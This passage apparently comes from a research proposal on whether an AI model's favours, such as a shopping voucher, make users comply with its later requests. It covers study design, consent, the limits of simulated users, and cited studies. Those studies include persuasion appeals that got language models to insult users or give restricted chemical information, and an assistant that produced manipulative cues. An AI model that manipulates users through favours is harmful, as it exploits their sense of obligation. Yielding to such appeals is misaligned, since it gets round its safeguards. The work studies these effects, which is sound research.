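To test concessions, the assistant can ask for 30 minutes of ratings and, if the person refuses, ask for three minutes instead. The comparison groups hear only the three-minute request. The analysis must include everyone who heard the larger request, even those who accepted it, to avoid repeating the unfair comparison in the Goslar robot experiment.

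To test the effect of delay, researchers could make the request immediately after the favour, after ten minutes of unrelated conversation, or a week later. Some people won't come back after a week, and the voucher may affect who does. Counting those who don't return as not complying keeps the groups comparable, though researchers should also report how many returned.

The assistant could also disclose its goal, for example by saying that its developer wants it to persuade people to rate pictures. It would be useful to test disclosure both before and after the assistant offers the voucher, because people who are told beforehand can turn the voucher down, while people who are told afterwards can only reconsider what it was for.

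Testing whether disclosure reduces the effect takes many participants, because it means comparing two uncertain results. To detect a fall from 12 points to 6 about 80% of the time, researchers would need eight groups of nearly 4,000 people, or about 31,000 in total. They should therefore first establish that the basic effect exists.

Another useful variant would have a human give the voucher. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,658 people, one of which used the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Participants considered it more acceptable to reject a generous offer if a language model had made it on someone's behalf than if a human had. This measures what people think is appropriate rather than what they do, but it suggests that an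 AI system's generosity may create less obligation than a human's.

### Consent and debriefing

Researchers can't explain the purpose of the experiment beforehand, because people who know that the voucher is a test may respond differently. They can ask participants to agree to a study of AI assistants and tell them that some details will be explained only at the end. Participants should also know that they can stop at any time and keep their payment.

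The existing studies limit harm to participants in two ways. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical decisions, excluded people with reported physical or mental health conditions, and afterwards explained which options were harmful and why. Akbulut and colleagues used decisions that seemed real but had low stakes, then debriefed people with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. The second approach suits an experiment on compliance better, because people give up nothing by agreeing to an imaginary request.

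The voucher should be real, and the people who didn't receive one should get the same amount at the end. If the assistant asks for personal data, the researchers can record only whether the person provided it and delete the data immediately. After the debriefing, participants should be able to withdraw their results. The researchers should report how many in each group do so, since the people who feel tricked may be the ones the favour influenced.

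Excluding vulnerable people protects them, but then the study can't show how they would respond. In the delay version, participants would go a week without knowing the study's purpose, which is a good reason to keep the request small. A shop could avoid recruitment by giving vouchers to randomly chosen customers, but those customers wouldn't have agreed to take part in an experiment on their sense of obligation.

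### Whether simulated users can replace people

Simulated users cost little and can't be harmed by losing money or revealing a secret. But an experiment on favours needs them to change their behaviour after a favour as much as people do. If they agree too often by the same amount in all four groups, the error cancels out when the groups are compared, but responding too strongly or too weakly to the favour biases the estimate of its effect.

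Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, used 1,777 real chatbot conversations to compare how often real and simulated users object to replies. People objected to 20.5% of replies that challenged their position and 8.2% of replies that endorsed it. A simulated user based on a GPT-6 model objected to 27.1% of each kind. Some other models came much closer to the difference between people's two rates, but objected too often overall. Showing the GPT-6 model examples of real replies brought its overall rate closer to people's, but didn't make it distinguish between challenges and endorsements. A simulator can therefore sound realistic and still produce wrong results about an effect.

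Simulated customers are also too easy to sell to. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and a model judge compared it with what the customer actually wrote. After a sales pitch, 75% of the simulated customers appeared to be considering the purchase, compared with 45% of the real ones. Telling the model that customers might lose interest made its average response more realistic, but it also made the simulated versions of eventual buyers too reluctant.

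Chen classified messages by sales tactic, and only 19 of them were attempts to build rapport, the category closest to a favour. That is too few to show whether simulated customers respond to friendliness as real ones do.

Random assignment doesn't ensure comparable groups when the users are simulated. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, point out that a language model uses the conversation to fill in whatever its instructions leave out about a character. If the assistant offers a voucher, the model may start playing a bargain hunter. Without the offer, the same instructions may produce someone who cares little about price. The two groups then contain different kinds of users, even though the researchers described them identically.

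Lin and colleagues propose checking traits that the treatment shouldn't change. After the conversation, researchers can ask each simulated user about its income before the experiment, for example, and calculate:

distance = ½ × sum of |share with the favour − share without it|

The sum covers every possible answer. If 60% of simulated users who received the voucher say they earned less than £30,000, compared with 50% of the others, the distance is 0.10. Small samples will produce some distance by chance, but a large distance means the groups differ in more than the favour. Adding relevant traits to the description can reduce the problem, but adding irrelevant ones sometimes makes it worse.

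*Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users are unusually polite. Limiting words such as "please" and "thank you" in the simulator's messages moved 11 of 18 test tasks into a different difficulty category. People may return favours partly out of politeness, so how polite the simulated users are could change the result of an experiment on favours. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) describes a test in which real people disclosed more when they had explicit control over their information, while some simulated users disclosed less. An experiment that asked simulated users for personal data could therefore find an effect in the wrong direction.

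Simulated users can also change the assistant's behaviour. In Google DeepMind's simulated policy conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies when the assistant was prompted to use them and 22.3% when it was given only a goal, both more than twice the rates with real people. Simulated users are useful for finding confusing instructions and choosing which favours to test, but estimating the effect requires real people.

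### Favours done for language models

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested favours in the other direction, from user to model. They asked GPT-4o mini to insult the user, and an appeal to reciprocity raised its compliance from 12% to 23%.

This doesn't show that the model reacts to favours as people do. In both versions of the message, the user claimed to have researched an answer for the model and then asked for a favour in return. The versions differed only in whether the user claimed to have spent "little time" or "all of my time" on the research. The experiment therefore compared a small favour with a large one and can't show what a favour adds to a plain request. In Goei's experiment on people, a favour that took more effort didn't increase compliance.

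Some of the model's other responses also look unlike a person's. Telling it that it had only 60 seconds to help raised compliance from 13% to 85%, although the deadline puts no practical pressure on software that answers in seconds. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn to respond to social cues because people return favours and defer to experts in the human writing used for training, and because training also rewards polite and cooperative answers. A model could reproduce the pattern without feeling anything like debt.

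A larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three newer models from different companies in 126,000 conversations, using requests for restricted chemical information. The reciprocity appeal raised compliance from about a quarter to just under a third, one of the smallest effects among seven types of appeal. Again, both versions included a favour, but one implied more effort. The researchers warn that the results depend heavily on wording and shouldn't be used as a general ranking of the appeals.

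These results are another reason to be cautious about simulated users. A language model playing a customer might agree to rate pictures after receiving a voucher because such exchanges usually go that way in its training text, even if real customers would keep the voucher and close the chat.
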